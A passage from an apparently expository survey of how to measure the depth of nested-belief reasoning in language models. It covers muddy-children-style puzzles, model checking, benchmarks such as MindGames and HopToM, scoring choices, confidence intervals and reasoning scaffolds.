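| Forehead with mirror | Their forehead is muddy | Everyone's forehead |
| Thirst | They are thirsty | Only their own state |
| Cards | They picked a red card | A random selection, averaging one card per person |

Sileo and Lernould limited the hypotheses to order two because problems with only three people were already hard enough. These problems can still require more than two levels of depth, because following the announcements also takes depth. By Arthaud and Rinard's count, a second-order hypothesis after three first-order announcements requires an observer with depth 5. Sorting the problems by the order of the hypothesis alone would therefore group easy ones with much harder ones.

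Random announcements can contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction. The generator therefore checks whether the premise implies an unrelated fact and discards the problem if it does. The final test set has 400 problems with at most three people, and half the hypotheses in each setup are true.

To look for shortcuts, Sileo and Lernould trained a small classifier on about 11,200 labelled problems. It answered 83% of new problems correctly. They assumed that the problems it answered correctly with high confidence contained superficial clues, and published its confidence for each problem so that others could filter out such problems. The assumption may be too strong, since a network trained on that many problems could have learned some of the logic. But the result shows that a model can score well above chance on these problems without being a good general reasoner.

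Two language-processing researchers answered 50 problems from each setup and averaged 94%. Most of their errors came from confusing "know whether" with "know that".

The results for language models are now mainly of historical interest. Pythia models, an open family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, improved with size only when the prompt included five solved examples. The GPT-3 family showed no clear improvement between 350 million and 174 billion parameters. On 20 random problems in May 2023, GPT-3.5 got 12 right and GPT-4 got 14. In one problem that GPT-4 got wrong, an announcement had stated that not everyone's forehead was muddy, and the hypothesis was that Robert could know whether everyone's forehead was muddy. GPT-4 answered "False" and explained why Robert could not be sure about his own forehead, which was not the question.

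### What the model checker stores

The labels in MindGames come from a model checker called SMCDEL. Listing every world quickly becomes impractical, because each additional fact doubles the number of combinations. Three foreheads can be muddy or clean in 8 ways, ten in 1,024 and twenty in more than a million. Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking*, describe what SMCDEL stores instead:

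- a list of the basic facts
- a law, which is a formula that every possible combination of facts must satisfy
- for each agent, the facts that the agent observes.

Each row of the observation matrix lists the facts that one agent observes. The agent cannot tell two worlds apart if they agree on all of those facts. A public announcement adds a condition to the law. To check whether Amy knows a statement, the program holds the facts she observes fixed and checks whether the statement is true for every way of filling in the others that satisfies the law. SMCDEL does this with compressed diagrams of the formulas, so it does not have to write out each combination.

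### Eliminating worlds by hand

With only a few agents, a simpler method works. Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, use it to label the harder half of a benchmark based on the muddy children puzzle. It works as follows:

1. List every combination of muddy and clean foreheads, and remove those that the announcement rules out.
2. Take each remaining world in turn. For each agent, find all the remaining worlds that match what the agent sees there. If the agent's own forehead is the same in all of them, the agent would know its state in that world.
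3. Compare these predictions with the answers the agents actually give, and remove every world where at least one agent would have answered differently.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each new round of answers.

Suppose Amy can see only Ben's forehead, Ben can see only Carol's, and Carol can see only Amy's. All three know who can see whom. Amy and Ben are muddy and Carol is clean. Their father announces that at least two of them are muddy, then asks each child, "Do you know whether your forehead is muddy?" They all answer at once.

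Four worlds fit the announcement. The letters work as before, so MMC means that only Carol is clean.

| World | Would Amy know? | Would Ben know? | Would Carol know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMC (actual) | no | yes | no |
| MCM | yes | no | no |
| CMM | no | no | yes |
| MMM | no | no | no |

In the actual world, Ben sees that Carol is clean. Since at least two children are muddy, he knows that he and Amy are muddy. Amy sees that Ben is muddy, which leaves MMC, CMM and MMM. She is clean in CMM and muddy in the other two, so she does not know whether she is muddy. Carol sees that Amy is muddy, which leaves MMC, MCM and MMM, so she does not know whether she is muddy either.

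The children therefore answer "no", "yes" and "no". Only the first row of the table has this pattern, which eliminates the other three worlds. In round two, all three children know their own state.

Amy could reason like this: "Ben knew straight away, and he can see only Carol's forehead. If Carol were muddy, he could not have known. So she is clean, and the two muddy ones must be Ben and me." Amy has to consider what Ben can see and what he could have concluded from it.

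### When counting is enough

If every child can see all the others, the solver does not need to list any worlds. Suppose k children are muddy and the father announces that at least q are. The muddy children then realize they are muddy in round |k − q| + 1.

A muddy child sees k − 1 muddy foreheads, so she knows the total is either k − 1 or k. If k equals q, the announcement rules out k − 1, and she knows in round one that she is muddy. If k is q + 1, there could be only q muddy children as far as she can tell. But those q children would then have known in round one, so when nobody does, she knows in round two. Each additional muddy child adds a round. The clean children find out one round after the muddy ones, once they hear the muddy children's answers. With |k − q| in place of k − q, the formula also covers announcements of the form "at most q", where the clean children find out first.

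The formula works because each round eliminates all the worlds with a particular number of muddy children. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces this for three muddy children who are told that at least one of them is muddy. The father's statement reduces the number of worlds from 8 to 7. The first round then removes the three worlds with one muddy child, leaving 4, and the second removes the three with two, leaving 1.

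The formula gives round |2 − 2| + 1 = 1 for both muddy children in the puzzle with Amy, Ben and Carol. This is right for Ben but wrong for Amy, who needs a second round. The formula uses only the number of muddy children, but what Amy knows depends on which foreheads she and Ben can see.

The formula can still hold when the pattern of observation is unusual. If all three children are muddy and each sees only the next one, they all answer "no" in round one. That leaves only MMM, so they all know in round two, as the formula predicts. A generator can compute the answer both ways and record the puzzles where the two agree.

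### Familiar stories and unfamiliar observations

Gabay and colleagues wanted to test whether a model works out who knows what or uses pattern-based reasoning, in which it matches a problem to a familiar template and applies that template's solution. They varied how familiar the story was and who could see whom.

Three of their seven stories are classics: the muddy children, wise men who cannot see the colour of their own hats, and islanders who do not know the colour of their own eyes. Language models have almost certainly met them in training. *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle* (2026) traces the first of these through two centuries of logical and literary publications. Gabay and colleagues wrote the other four stories themselves:

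- tenants wearing coloured lanyards that show whether their flats passed a safety inspection
- patients who learn everyone's health-screening result except their own
- gymnasts who learn who else has reached an Olympic final
- singers with stickers on their backs that show who made a list of rising talents.

They searched for published epistemic puzzles with these settings and found none. The new stories keep the public announcement of a number and the repeated rounds of questions, so a model could still recognise the puzzle.

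In the symmetric puzzles, every agent sees all the others but not themselves. In the asymmetric ones, the generator fills the observation matrix at random, except that the respondent can never see its own status. Other agents may see their own, so when one of them says "I know", the answer may reveal nothing about anyone else.

The model always plays one of ten agents. Its prompt contains the announcement, what the agent can see and everyone's earlier answers. It is asked whether its agent is marked (muddy, or the story's equivalent) and must answer "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". Gabay and colleagues ask this only in the pivotal round, the first in which the agent can work out its status. The correct answer in that round is always "Yes" or "No", while in earlier rounds it is "I don't know". In later rounds, the history includes the answer the agent gave in the pivotal round, which can help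 the model.

Each of the seven stories has 100 symmetric and 100 asymmetric puzzles, for 1,400 in all. Every story uses the same 200 logical problems, so a difference in results between stories cannot come from one having harder problems. Because the problems repeat, the 1,400 puzzles also provide much less independent evidence than 1,400 distinct problems would.

The symmetric set appears to include every possible case. With ten agents and a bound of at least one, there are 55 combinations of k and q in which the respondent is marked and 45 in which it is not, matching the numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers that Gabay and colleagues report.

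The pivotal-round rule creates an unintended shortcut in these puzzles. A marked agent reaches its pivotal round before anyone has said "I know", while an unmarked agent reaches it just after the marked agents have said so. A model can therefore solve all 100 symmetric puzzles without the bound, the number of marked agents or the closed formula, by answering "No" if anyone has already said "I know" and "Yes" otherwise. Adding questions from earlier rounds would break this shortcut, because the correct answer would then sometimes be "I don't know".

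Gabay and colleagues labelled the asymmetric puzzles by eliminating worlds. All of these puzzles have a bound of eight and a pivotal round of three. In round one, the agent needs only the announcement and what it can see, and in round two it also needs one set of answers. Round three is the first in which the agent has to consider what others concluded from one another's answers. The bound is eight because most random puzzles that become solvable in exactly round three have a bound of about eight.

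### Scores in all four conditions

Gabay and colleagues tested nine models but left five out of the main comparison because they scored only 46% to 52% on the symmetric muddy children puzzles. The table gives macro F1 scores for the other four. The F1 score for "Yes" combines the share of a model's "Yes" answers that are correct with the share of true "Yes" cases it finds, and the F1 score for "No" is calculated the same way. Macro F1 is the average of the two, and a perfect score is 1.

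| Model | Classic, symmetric | New, symmetric | Classic, asymmetric | New, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |

New stories barely affected the symmetric scores, although earlier work had found that changing names or numbers in a problem could greatly reduce models' performance. Random observation sharply lowered every model's score.

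Guessing provides a baseline for the asymmetric scores. The correct answer is "Yes" in 60 of the 100 puzzles, so a model that chose "Yes" or "No" at random would score about 0.49, and one that always answered "Yes" would score about 0.38. Gemini's score on the classic stories is therefore no better than guessing. GPT-5's is lower than it would be if the model had always answered "Yes", and GPT-5-nano's 0.08 would be very hard to reach by answering only "Yes" and "No". The most likely explanation is that these two models often answered "I don't know", which counts as wrong for both classes.

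An honest reasoner would also answer "I don't know" when a puzzle has more levels of nested belief than it can track, whereas a confident wrong answer suggests a mistake. Both have the same effect on accuracy, so a test of depth should report them separately.

Gabay and colleagues infer from the drop that the models have a limited ability to reason about knowledge and do well on symmetric puzzles because the structure is familiar. They point out that a solver working from first principles would follow the same procedure for both kinds. But that procedure takes more work when each agent sees something different, and the model also has to read a grid of 100 numbers correctly. The drop therefore shows that success on symmetric puzzles does not carry over to asymmetric ones, but it does not show how much of the difficulty comes from nested knowledge.

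The story affected scores on the asymmetric puzzles, but not in a consistent direction. GPT-5-nano did better with the classics, and Gabay and colleagues suggest that it relies on recognising them. GPT-5 did better with the new stories, which they attribute to the classics triggering misleading associations. Both explanations are plausible, but a change in how often each model answered "I don't know" could produce the same scores.

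These four models date from 2025. You and colleagues tested the newer GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but on story questions instead of puzzles like these, so the asymmetric scores may well understate what the best models of late 2026 can do.

### Which settings make a puzzle harder?

A generator lets the tester adjust the number of agents, the number and kind of announcements, the order of the question and the number of worlds. Complexity theory can help predict which of these affect a puzzle's difficulty, at least for a computer solving the worst cases.

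Van de Pol and colleagues analysed a general version of the task, in which an observer starts with a model of a situation, sees a series of actions and must decide whether a statement about beliefs is then true. This problem is PSPACE-complete. To find out what makes it hard, they considered seven features, including the number of agents, the number of actions and the modal depth of the statement. For each combination of features, they asked whether the problem becomes manageable when those features stay small and everything else grows.

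The problem is NP-hard even when the statement has a modal depth of one. It remains hard with fixed limits on the number of agents and the length of the statement as well. One of the proofs, like Arthaud and Rinard's, creates a world for every assignment of true and false to the variables. Further actions then mark the worlds that satisfy a given formula. The final question is only whether a marked world exists, so it can be very short, and all the difficulty comes from the story.

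Van de Pol and colleagues found only one combination to be sufficient: a small number of actions, each with few possible versions. A public announcement has one version because everyone knows what happened, while a secret message has at least two because some people think nothing happened. If each of u actions has at most e versions, the model grows by a factor of at most eᵘ. Ten public announcements do not enlarge it (1¹⁰ = 1), but ten secret messages with two versions each could make it 1,024 times larger. This suggests that the model's final size is one source of difficulty.

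The puzzles in this section use only public announcements, so their models never grow, but the starting model may already be large. Behnke and colleagues show that checking a statement about public announcements takes polynomial time if the input lists every world, but is PSPACE-complete, even without any announcements, if the input gives only the facts, the law and what each agent observes. A written puzzle is much closer to the second kind of input. In the worst case, adding agents makes checking harder because each one brings a new fact and doubles the number of combinations. Sileo and Lernould recommend adding agents once language models can solve the puzzles with two or three.

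But the number of worlds does not explain the scores in Gabay and colleagues' benchmark. The four models solved nearly all the symmetric puzzles and did poorly on the asymmetric ones. Every asymmetric puzzle has ten agents and a bound of eight, so it starts with only 56 worlds. Of the 100 symmetric puzzles, 91 start with more, and those with a bound of one start with 1,023. When a simple rule gives the answer, a model does not have to consider the worlds, so solving a symmetric puzzle that takes ten rounds is weak evidence of deep reasoning.

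Van de Pol and colleagues note that a task can be tractable and still exceed a person's working memory, so their complexity results also do not show that nesting is easy for people or language models. The results remove one reason to expect higher orders of belief to cause difficulty, but finding out whether they do in practice requires an experiment.

Generated puzzles are well suited to that experiment, because a tester can ask questions of different orders about the same set of worlds. Take Amy, Ben and Carol just after their father has spoken, before any of them has answered:

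1. Does Ben know whether he is muddy? (Order one. Yes.)
2. Does Amy know whether Ben knows whether he is muddy? (Order two. No, because he knows in MMC but not in CMM or MMM.)
3. Does Carol know whether Amy knows whether Ben knows whether he is muddy? (Order three. No, because Amy knows this in MCM but not in MMC or MMM.)

All three questions involve the same people, facts and announcement, whereas in most story benchmarks a genuine extra layer also adds an event to remember. The questions have to be asked before the first round of answers. After that round, only one possible world is left and everything about it is common knowledge, so a model could answer "Yes" to all three questions without following any of the layers.

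### Wording, prompts and fixed settings

The checker guarantees the answer to a formula, but the respondent sees only the English. If Carol knows that she is clean, "Carol knows whether she is muddy" is true, but "Carol knows that she is muddy" is false. This is her situation in round two of the worked example, so she should answer "yes" if her father asks "Do you know whether you are muddy?" but "no" if he asks "Do you know that you are muddy?" *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle* explains that the same choice of words determines whether the clean children ever step forward in the traditional version. A tester can avoid confusion by writing "knows that she is muddy or knows that she is clean", though this makes the sentences longer.

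A puzzle also has to state what each agent knows about what the others can see. World elimination assumes that everyone knows the whole observation matrix. Gabay and colleagues give the model the matrix, but their prompts do not tell it that the agents know the matrix too. In the muddy children version, the father only "arranges them in a certain order that creates an observation matrix". In the gymnastics version, the coach gives each gymnast a sheet with some of the others' results and forbids them to share the information. A careful reader might conclude that the gymnasts do not know whose results the others have seen. Their answers would then reveal less than the solver assumes from round two onwards, and "I don't know" could be the right response in round three. One more sentence would settle this: "Everyone knows who can see whom, and everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on."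 Another should state that all the agents reason perfectly.

The order in which the model has to write its response can matter even more. Gabay and colleagues' prompts ask for the answer first and an explanation on the next line, and their scoring program reads only the first line. The four models in the main comparison normally reason before they write a visible answer, so this format affects them little. A model that doesn't do this has to answer before it has worked anything out. This may be why Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in early 2026, scored 46% on symmetric muddy children puzzles that a one-line rule can solve. Gabay and colleagues do not report whether its thinking mode was on, so the score is weak evidence of how well it can reason about knowledge.

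Finally, the asymmetric puzzles keep the number of agents, the bound and the pivotal round fixed. This makes comparisons between stories cleaner, but the results cannot show at what point a language model begins to fail. To find that point, a tester needs asymmetric puzzles whose pivotal rounds differ, with a range of world counts for each round, so that longer chains of reasoning do not always come with more worlds.

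## Running the test and turning accuracy into a depth estimate

To turn a model's right and wrong answers into a claim such as "this model can track three levels of belief", the tester has to decide how to run the model, how to score its answers and what accuracy counts as success. The measured depth holds only for that type of question, that threshold and that way of running the model. HopToM, the benchmark of full-order questions, is a good worked example because You and colleagues ran the same models in several ways.

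### What counts as the system

The tester can run the model bare, so that it has to answer immediately, or let it write out its reasoning at length first. The tester can also put the model in a scaffold, a fixed procedure or program that does part of the task, such as recording who saw which event.

*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* describes a very strict test, in which models could not reason in writing. For each true-or-false statement in MoToMQA, Street and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model assigned to "true" and "false" as its next word, and took the more probable one as its answer. In HopToM's main runs, You and colleagues had the models write their answers but did not request extended thinking.

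The choice depends on what the tester wants to know. If a model will help with negotiations, the tester should give it the thinking time and tools it will have there. A run with neither is better for finding out what the model can do without notes.

### Answer format and chance

Suppose a respondent knows half the answers and guesses the rest. It will score about 75% on true-or-false questions, 57% on questions with seven options and 53% on questions with fifteen options, as in Hi-ToM. In general, if it knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest correctly at rate c, its expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)c.

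A 50% threshold is therefore useless for true-or-false questions. LaMDA, an older Google model, answered "true" to every statement in MoToMQA. Half of the statements at each order were true, so it scored 50% and would have passed every order. PaLM, another Google model, answered "true" to 73% of statements when the question ended "true or false?" but to only 47% when it ended "false or true?"

Each story mentions only a few places, so a model that guesses will sometimes be right. Written answers have no fixed chance level, but a tester can estimate how often guesses are right by scoring a program that picks a random place from each story.

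Guessing does not explain everything that answer options do. You and colleagues asked the same 900 questions, certified ones and controls together, in both formats:

| Model | Written answers | Seven options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.4% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.0% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.2% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.2% | 30.0% |

If Claude Opus 5.5 had known 34% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would have scored about 43% with seven options. You et al. suggest that options also let a model eliminate wrong answers. Options can also lower a score, as they did for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One of the seven was always "I don't know", which was never correct. GPT-6 Sol leads by 19 points in one format and trails by 34 in the other, so depth measured with options is a poor predictor of depth measured without them.

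### Scoring questions or whole stories

Most benchmarks score each question separately. Under joint scoring, a model gets credit at order three only if it also answers the first- and second-order questions about the same story correctly. Joint scoring suits the idea of a depth bound, since an agent that can follow three layers should not fail at two. It also catches inconsistent answers. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) notes that models tested on FanToM, a benchmark of conversations that people join and leave, could answer one question correctly and fail a logically related one.

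You et al. report only a separate score for each order, but these scores put limits on the joint ones. GPT-6 Sol missed 8% of the first-order questions and 38% of the second-order ones, so it answered both correctly in at least 54% of texts. Its joint score for the first three orders must lie between 12.5% and 58.5%, and would be about 33% if errors at different orders were independent. With a threshold of 50%, GPT-6 Sol's jointly scored depth is therefore at least two, and can be three only if most of the errors fell in the same texts.

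Joint scoring also penalizes careless mistakes more heavily. If a model has an independent 90% chance of answering each of three questions correctly, it will get all three right only 73% of the time.

### Controls for memory and story length

Factual questions like those in MoToMQA can show whether a respondent has followed the story. People got 97.5% of MoToMQA's factual statements right and 90.4% of its statements about mental states, and GPT-4 got 94.3% and 88.6%. GPT-3.5 got only 62.9% of the factual statements right, so its 52.5% on mental states is poor evidence about nested belief. Street and colleagues let some people keep the story on screen while they answered, which made no significant difference.

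However, a list of facts has no nesting. O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues argue in *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks* (2015) that a proper control should nest something other than mental states. Their example is "Portia's dog Fido's ball", where each thing belongs to the one before. If a model fails at four layers of possession as well as four of belief, it probably has trouble with nesting in general.

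HopToM has neither kind of control. All its questions are about beliefs, and none are about where the object actually is. When a model misses a first-order question, the scores don't show whether it lost track of the object or of what the character knew.

The age of the relevant event also affects accuracy. In HopToM's certified questions, each added layer depends on an earlier event, so deeper questions also require the model to look further back. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, found that looking back can be hard even without extra layers. They generated conversations in which a speaker changes their mind at a planned point, then asked what the speaker believed before and after. Six models were much better at giving the current belief than the earlier one. The models were fairly weak, such as LLaMA 3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini, so the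 effect may be smaller in newer models.

A suitable control for the cake story is "Before Carol left, where did Amy think the cake was?" This question depends on the same event as the third-order question about Amy, Ben and Carol, but has only one layer of belief. A correct answer shows that the model has retained the event.

### From accuracy to measured depth

A simple rule defines measured depth as the highest order at which accuracy reaches the threshold, provided that it also does so at every lower order. Here are the results for bare models on HopToM's certified questions, with 200 questions at each order:

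| Model | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 | Depth at 50% | Depth at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% | 1 | 0 |

GPT-6 Sol's measured depth is three if the threshold is 50% and one if it is 80%. Neither threshold is the correct one. The lower one tests whether the model is right at least half the time, and the higher one is closer to what someone relying on the answers would want. Near a threshold, a few answers can also change the measured depth. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 98 of the 200 second-order questions correctly, and two more correct answers would have raised its depth at 50% from one to two. Testers should therefore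 always publish the accuracy at each order along with the depth.

### How certain is the estimate?

If the 200 answers at each order were independent, the standard error of an accuracy p would be √(p(1 − p)/200). For GPT-6 Sol's third-order score, this is 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from 51.7% to 65.3%. The whole interval lies above 50%, so a depth of three seems fairly safe.

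The answers are not independent. The 200 questions at each order come from only ten plots, and the 20 questions from each plot all have the same belief structure. A model that misunderstands that structure in one question will probably misunderstand it in the others, even if the object changes from a cake to a passport.

Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives it as 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of questions in each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the total number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

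You and colleagues do not report results for each plot, so ρ is unknown. If it were 0.2, the design effect would be 1 + 0.2 × 19 = 4.8, and the 200 questions would be worth about 42 independent ones. GPT-6 Sol's intervals would then be more than twice as wide:

| Order | Accuracy | 95% interval if independent | 95% interval if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0% | 88.2–95.8% | 83.8–100% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 55.3–68.7% | 47.3–76.7% |
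| 3 | 58.5% | 51.7–65.3% | 43.5–73.5% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 26.0–39.0% | 18.3–46.7% |
| 5 | 36.0% | 29.3–42.7% | 21.4–50.6% |

With ρ = 0.2, GPT-6 Sol's depth at the 50% threshold could easily be one, two or three. Even a ρ of 0.03 would put 50% inside the third-order interval.

Someone with the individual answers does not have to guess ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which take the similarity within groups from the data. For HopToM the calculation would be:

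1. Score each answer 1 or 0 and subtract the overall accuracy.
2. Add up the differences within each plot.
3. Square the ten sums and add them together.
4. Take the square root and divide by 200.

This gives roughly the ordinary standard error when results within each plot are unrelated, and counts each plot as a single observation when they are identical.

But ten groups are too few for this method to be reliable. *GYROval* cites work by Cameron and Miller showing that the method tends to underestimate the error when there are few groups, and gives about 50 as the usual minimum. Replacing 1.96 with 2.26, the multiplier for ten groups, partly corrects this. With ρ = 0.2, it widens the third-order interval to 41–76%.

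Using more plots would help much more than adding variants. If ρ stayed at 0.2, doubling the variants would produce 400 questions, equivalent to only 45 independent ones. Spreading the original 200 questions over 40 plots would make them equivalent to 111. Repeated runs of the same question don't add independent questions either, so the tester should average them before calculating the standard error.

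### The shape of the curve

Arthaud and Rinard's logic predicts that accuracy will drop sharply to guessing beyond the depth bound. Alternatively, the model may be equally likely to go wrong at each added layer, which would multiply accuracy by the same factor each time. A factor of about 0.79 would take GPT-6 Sol from 92% at order one to 36% at order five.

| Order | Observed | Sharp cutoff after order 3 | Constant loss per layer |
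|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 92.0% | 72.8% |
| 3 | 58.5% | 92.0% | 57.5% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 34.3% | 45.5% |
| 5 | 36.0% | 34.3% | 36.0% |

The cutoff column uses the average of the last two scores as the guessing rate. Its predictions are 30 points too high at order two and 33.5 points too high at order three. Constant loss fits better, but its predictions are still 11 points too high at order two and 13 points too high at order four.

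The observed scores look more like a staircase, dropping sharply at orders two and four and changing little after each drop. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash both show this pattern, and both scored higher at order three than at order two. Only DeepSeek-V4-Pro declined steadily up to order four.

This pattern may come from the questions rather than the models. Each plot accounts for ten percentage points at each order, so one or two unusually hard plots could produce a visible drop. You et al. also tried the certified questions from three plots on 20 people, who scored 58.3%, 31.7%, 58.3%, 6.7% and 11.7% at orders one to five. Their scores also dipped at orders two and four. Unusually hard questions at those orders are a more likely explanation than people and language models both struggling with even numbers of layers.

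A gradual decline in average accuracy can also hide sharp cutoffs. If a model could follow two levels of belief in some plots and five in others, its average accuracy would fall gradually even though its accuracy on each plot fell all at once. Measuring accuracy separately for each plot would reveal this.

### Why leading models miss first-order questions

The four bare models averaged only 73.5% on first-order questions. This is surprising, because when Lei and colleagues asked four models to reason step by step through first-order questions from Big-ToM, a set of short everyday stories, the models scored between 93% and 99%.

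HopToM's stories are harder to follow. Each one has to support a fifth-order question, so it contains at least five relevant events even when the question is first-order. Average first-order accuracy on the narratives rose to 90.3% when You and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, so most of the original errors probably came from losing track of the story.

Wilson and colleagues noticed something similar in adults, who did worse than expected on second-order questions even though many five- and six-year-olds pass standard second-order tests. They attributed this to their stories, which had to be complicated enough for fifth-order questions and were also used for the easier ones.

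To see how much accuracy depends on the story alone, a tester can add factual questions to the long stories and ask some first- and second-order questions about short ones. This is better than dividing each score by the model's first-order score, which rewards a model for failing easy questions. Division would change DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results for orders one to four to 100%, 82%, 54% and 24%, raising its depth at 80% from zero to two. That would put it ahead of GPT-6 Sol, whose second-order score would become 67%.

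### What thinking and scaffolds change

The simplest way to help a model is chain-of-thought prompting, which asks it to reason step by step. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) notes that this improved performance in at least a few earlier tests. Lei and colleagues point out that the gains were small on several benchmarks, and that a model can make more errors if it starts from the wrong character's perspective.

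On HopToM, chain-of-thought prompting clearly improved accuracy on higher-order questions, and extended thinking improved it more. Average accuracy at order four was 20.0% for models using neither, 39.3% with chain-of-thought prompting and 60.5% with extended thinking. At order five, the figures were 21.9%, 34.8% and 57.9%. With a pass threshold of 50%, a model that fails fourth-order questions without either method may therefore pass them with extended thinking.

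You et al. also compared three scaffolds. TimeToM assigns time points to the events in a story and works out which ones each character has access to. For a nested question, it keeps only the time points that all the named characters share, then asks a first-order question about them. In the cake story, Amy, Ben and Carol share only event 1, so TimeToM correctly answers "the box". But the shared time points are the same whether the question is about A's belief about B or B's belief about A, so the method can fail when only one of them knows what the other saw. For example, Ayla and Murat both saw the chocolate move to the toy box, but Ayla did not know that Murat was watching. If TimeToM counts this as a shared event, it will wrongly conclude that Ayla thinks Murat will look in the toy box.

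RecToM, Lei and colleagues' own method, builds one character's perspective inside another's:

1. The model lists the facts that each event changes, and a program uses the list to record how things stand after each event.
2. The model works out what the outermost character could observe. Where the character missed something, their last belief carries over.
3. The resulting version of the story becomes the starting point for the next character, and so on along the chain.
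4. The model answers a plain factual question from the final version.

In the cake story, Amy's version contains all three events. Ben's version inside Amy's stops at event 2, and Carol's version inside Ben's stops at event 1, so the answer to "Where is the cake?" is "the box". Lei and colleagues prove that belief defined in this way satisfies KD45. Positive and negative introspection hold because building the same character's perspective twice in a row gives the same result as building it once.

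HopTrace (You et al.) handles the nesting with an ordinary program instead of the model. The model reads the story once and writes a record for each event, stating where the object was or was said to be, who knew this, and who knew that they knew. The program then finds the latest record that supports each belief prefix and returns the location given in the last record it finds.

The table gives GPT-6 Sol's results with each method. All rows except the first cover only the 100 narratives.

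| Way of running GPT-6 Sol | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 | Depth at 50% | Depth at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% | 3 | 1 |
| Chain of thought | 94% | 58% | 52% | 42% | 44% | 3 | 1 |
| TimeToM | 78% | 83% | 56% | 58% | 50% | 5 | 0 |
| RecToM | 85% | 74% | 52% | 58% | 36% | 4 | 1 |
| HopTrace | 89% | 70% | 67% | 76% | 90% | 5 | 1 |

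With HopTrace, GPT-6 Sol was more accurate at order five than at order one, but its depth at 80% is only one because its accuracy at order two was below 80%. A single depth figure is a poor summary when a system's accuracy does not fall as the order increases.

HopTrace also used only about 4,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) per story to answer nine questions, while RecToM used about 165,000 to answer five. When You and colleagues combined HopTrace with extended thinking, average accuracy reached 83.2% at order four and 85.8% at order five.

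HopTrace's program finds its answers with the same rule that You and colleagues used to certify HopToM's questions. When they gave the program correct records for 90 questions, it answered all of them correctly, as it should if the answer key follows the rule. HopTrace's score therefore mainly measures how accurately a model can turn a story into records. If the rule were wrong about what a character would believe, this test might not reveal it.

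The rule has some independent support. When applied to records made directly from the event logs, it reproduced 98.5% of ExploreToM's published answers to questions about locations. You et al. also had the models apply the rule themselves. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well as when the program applied it, while Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell to 34.4% and 29.2%. The two stronger models could evidently handle the nesting once the story was in a suitable form.

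### One method, two very different scores

Lei et al. report that RecToM scored 100% on Hi-ToM with GPT-5.4 and with Qwen3.5, and 98.5% with Gemini 3 Flash. You et al. later measured an average of 72% for the same method on the same benchmark. The two studies used different sets of models, but both included Gemini 3 Flash, which scored only 67.5% with RecToM in the second study.

Its chain-of-thought score also fell, from 92.25% to 70.6%. Much of the difference must therefore come from something that affected both methods, possibly the choice of questions. Lei and colleagues selected 400 tasks, 80 at each order, without explaining how. You and colleagues used all 600 questions, of which 138 appear twice with contradictory official answers. If they scored both copies, a method that always gives the same answer to the same question could get at most 1,062 of 1,200 right, or 88.5%. HopTrace's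 best score was 87.6%, just below that limit. Lei and colleagues' selection almost certainly included few of the contradictory pairs, since two of their models got everything right.

The amount of thinking may also have contributed. Lei and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash at its default setting, high reasoning effort, while You and colleagues did not request extended thinking. But RecToM still scored 97.25% with Gemini 3 Flash at low effort in Lei and colleagues' tests, so the difference in thinking could explain a large drop only if no extended thinking is much worse than a little.

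RecToM lost about nine points more than chain-of-thought prompting did, which suggests a problem with how You and colleagues adapted it. Lei and colleagues' prompts for Hi-ToM include rules about what characters can observe. For example, everyone notices when someone enters or leaves a room, but only the speaker and the listener know about a private message. Losing or changing such rules could easily cause errors. The appendix that You and colleagues cite for their adapted prompts gives only running times, so readers cannot check whether they kept the rules intact.

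Even the perfect score does not establish a depth of four, because very few of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions are full-order. Anyone comparing scaffolds should publish the prompts and the list of questions with the scores.

### How deep people can go

The usual test for adults goes back to a 1998 study by Peter Kinderman, Robin Dunbar and Richard Bentall. Participants hear stories about social situations and judge statements about what the characters think and want. According to O'Grady and colleagues, studies using this test found a marked drop in accuracy after four levels. Dunbar and others call this a limit of five, because they also count the participant's own belief.

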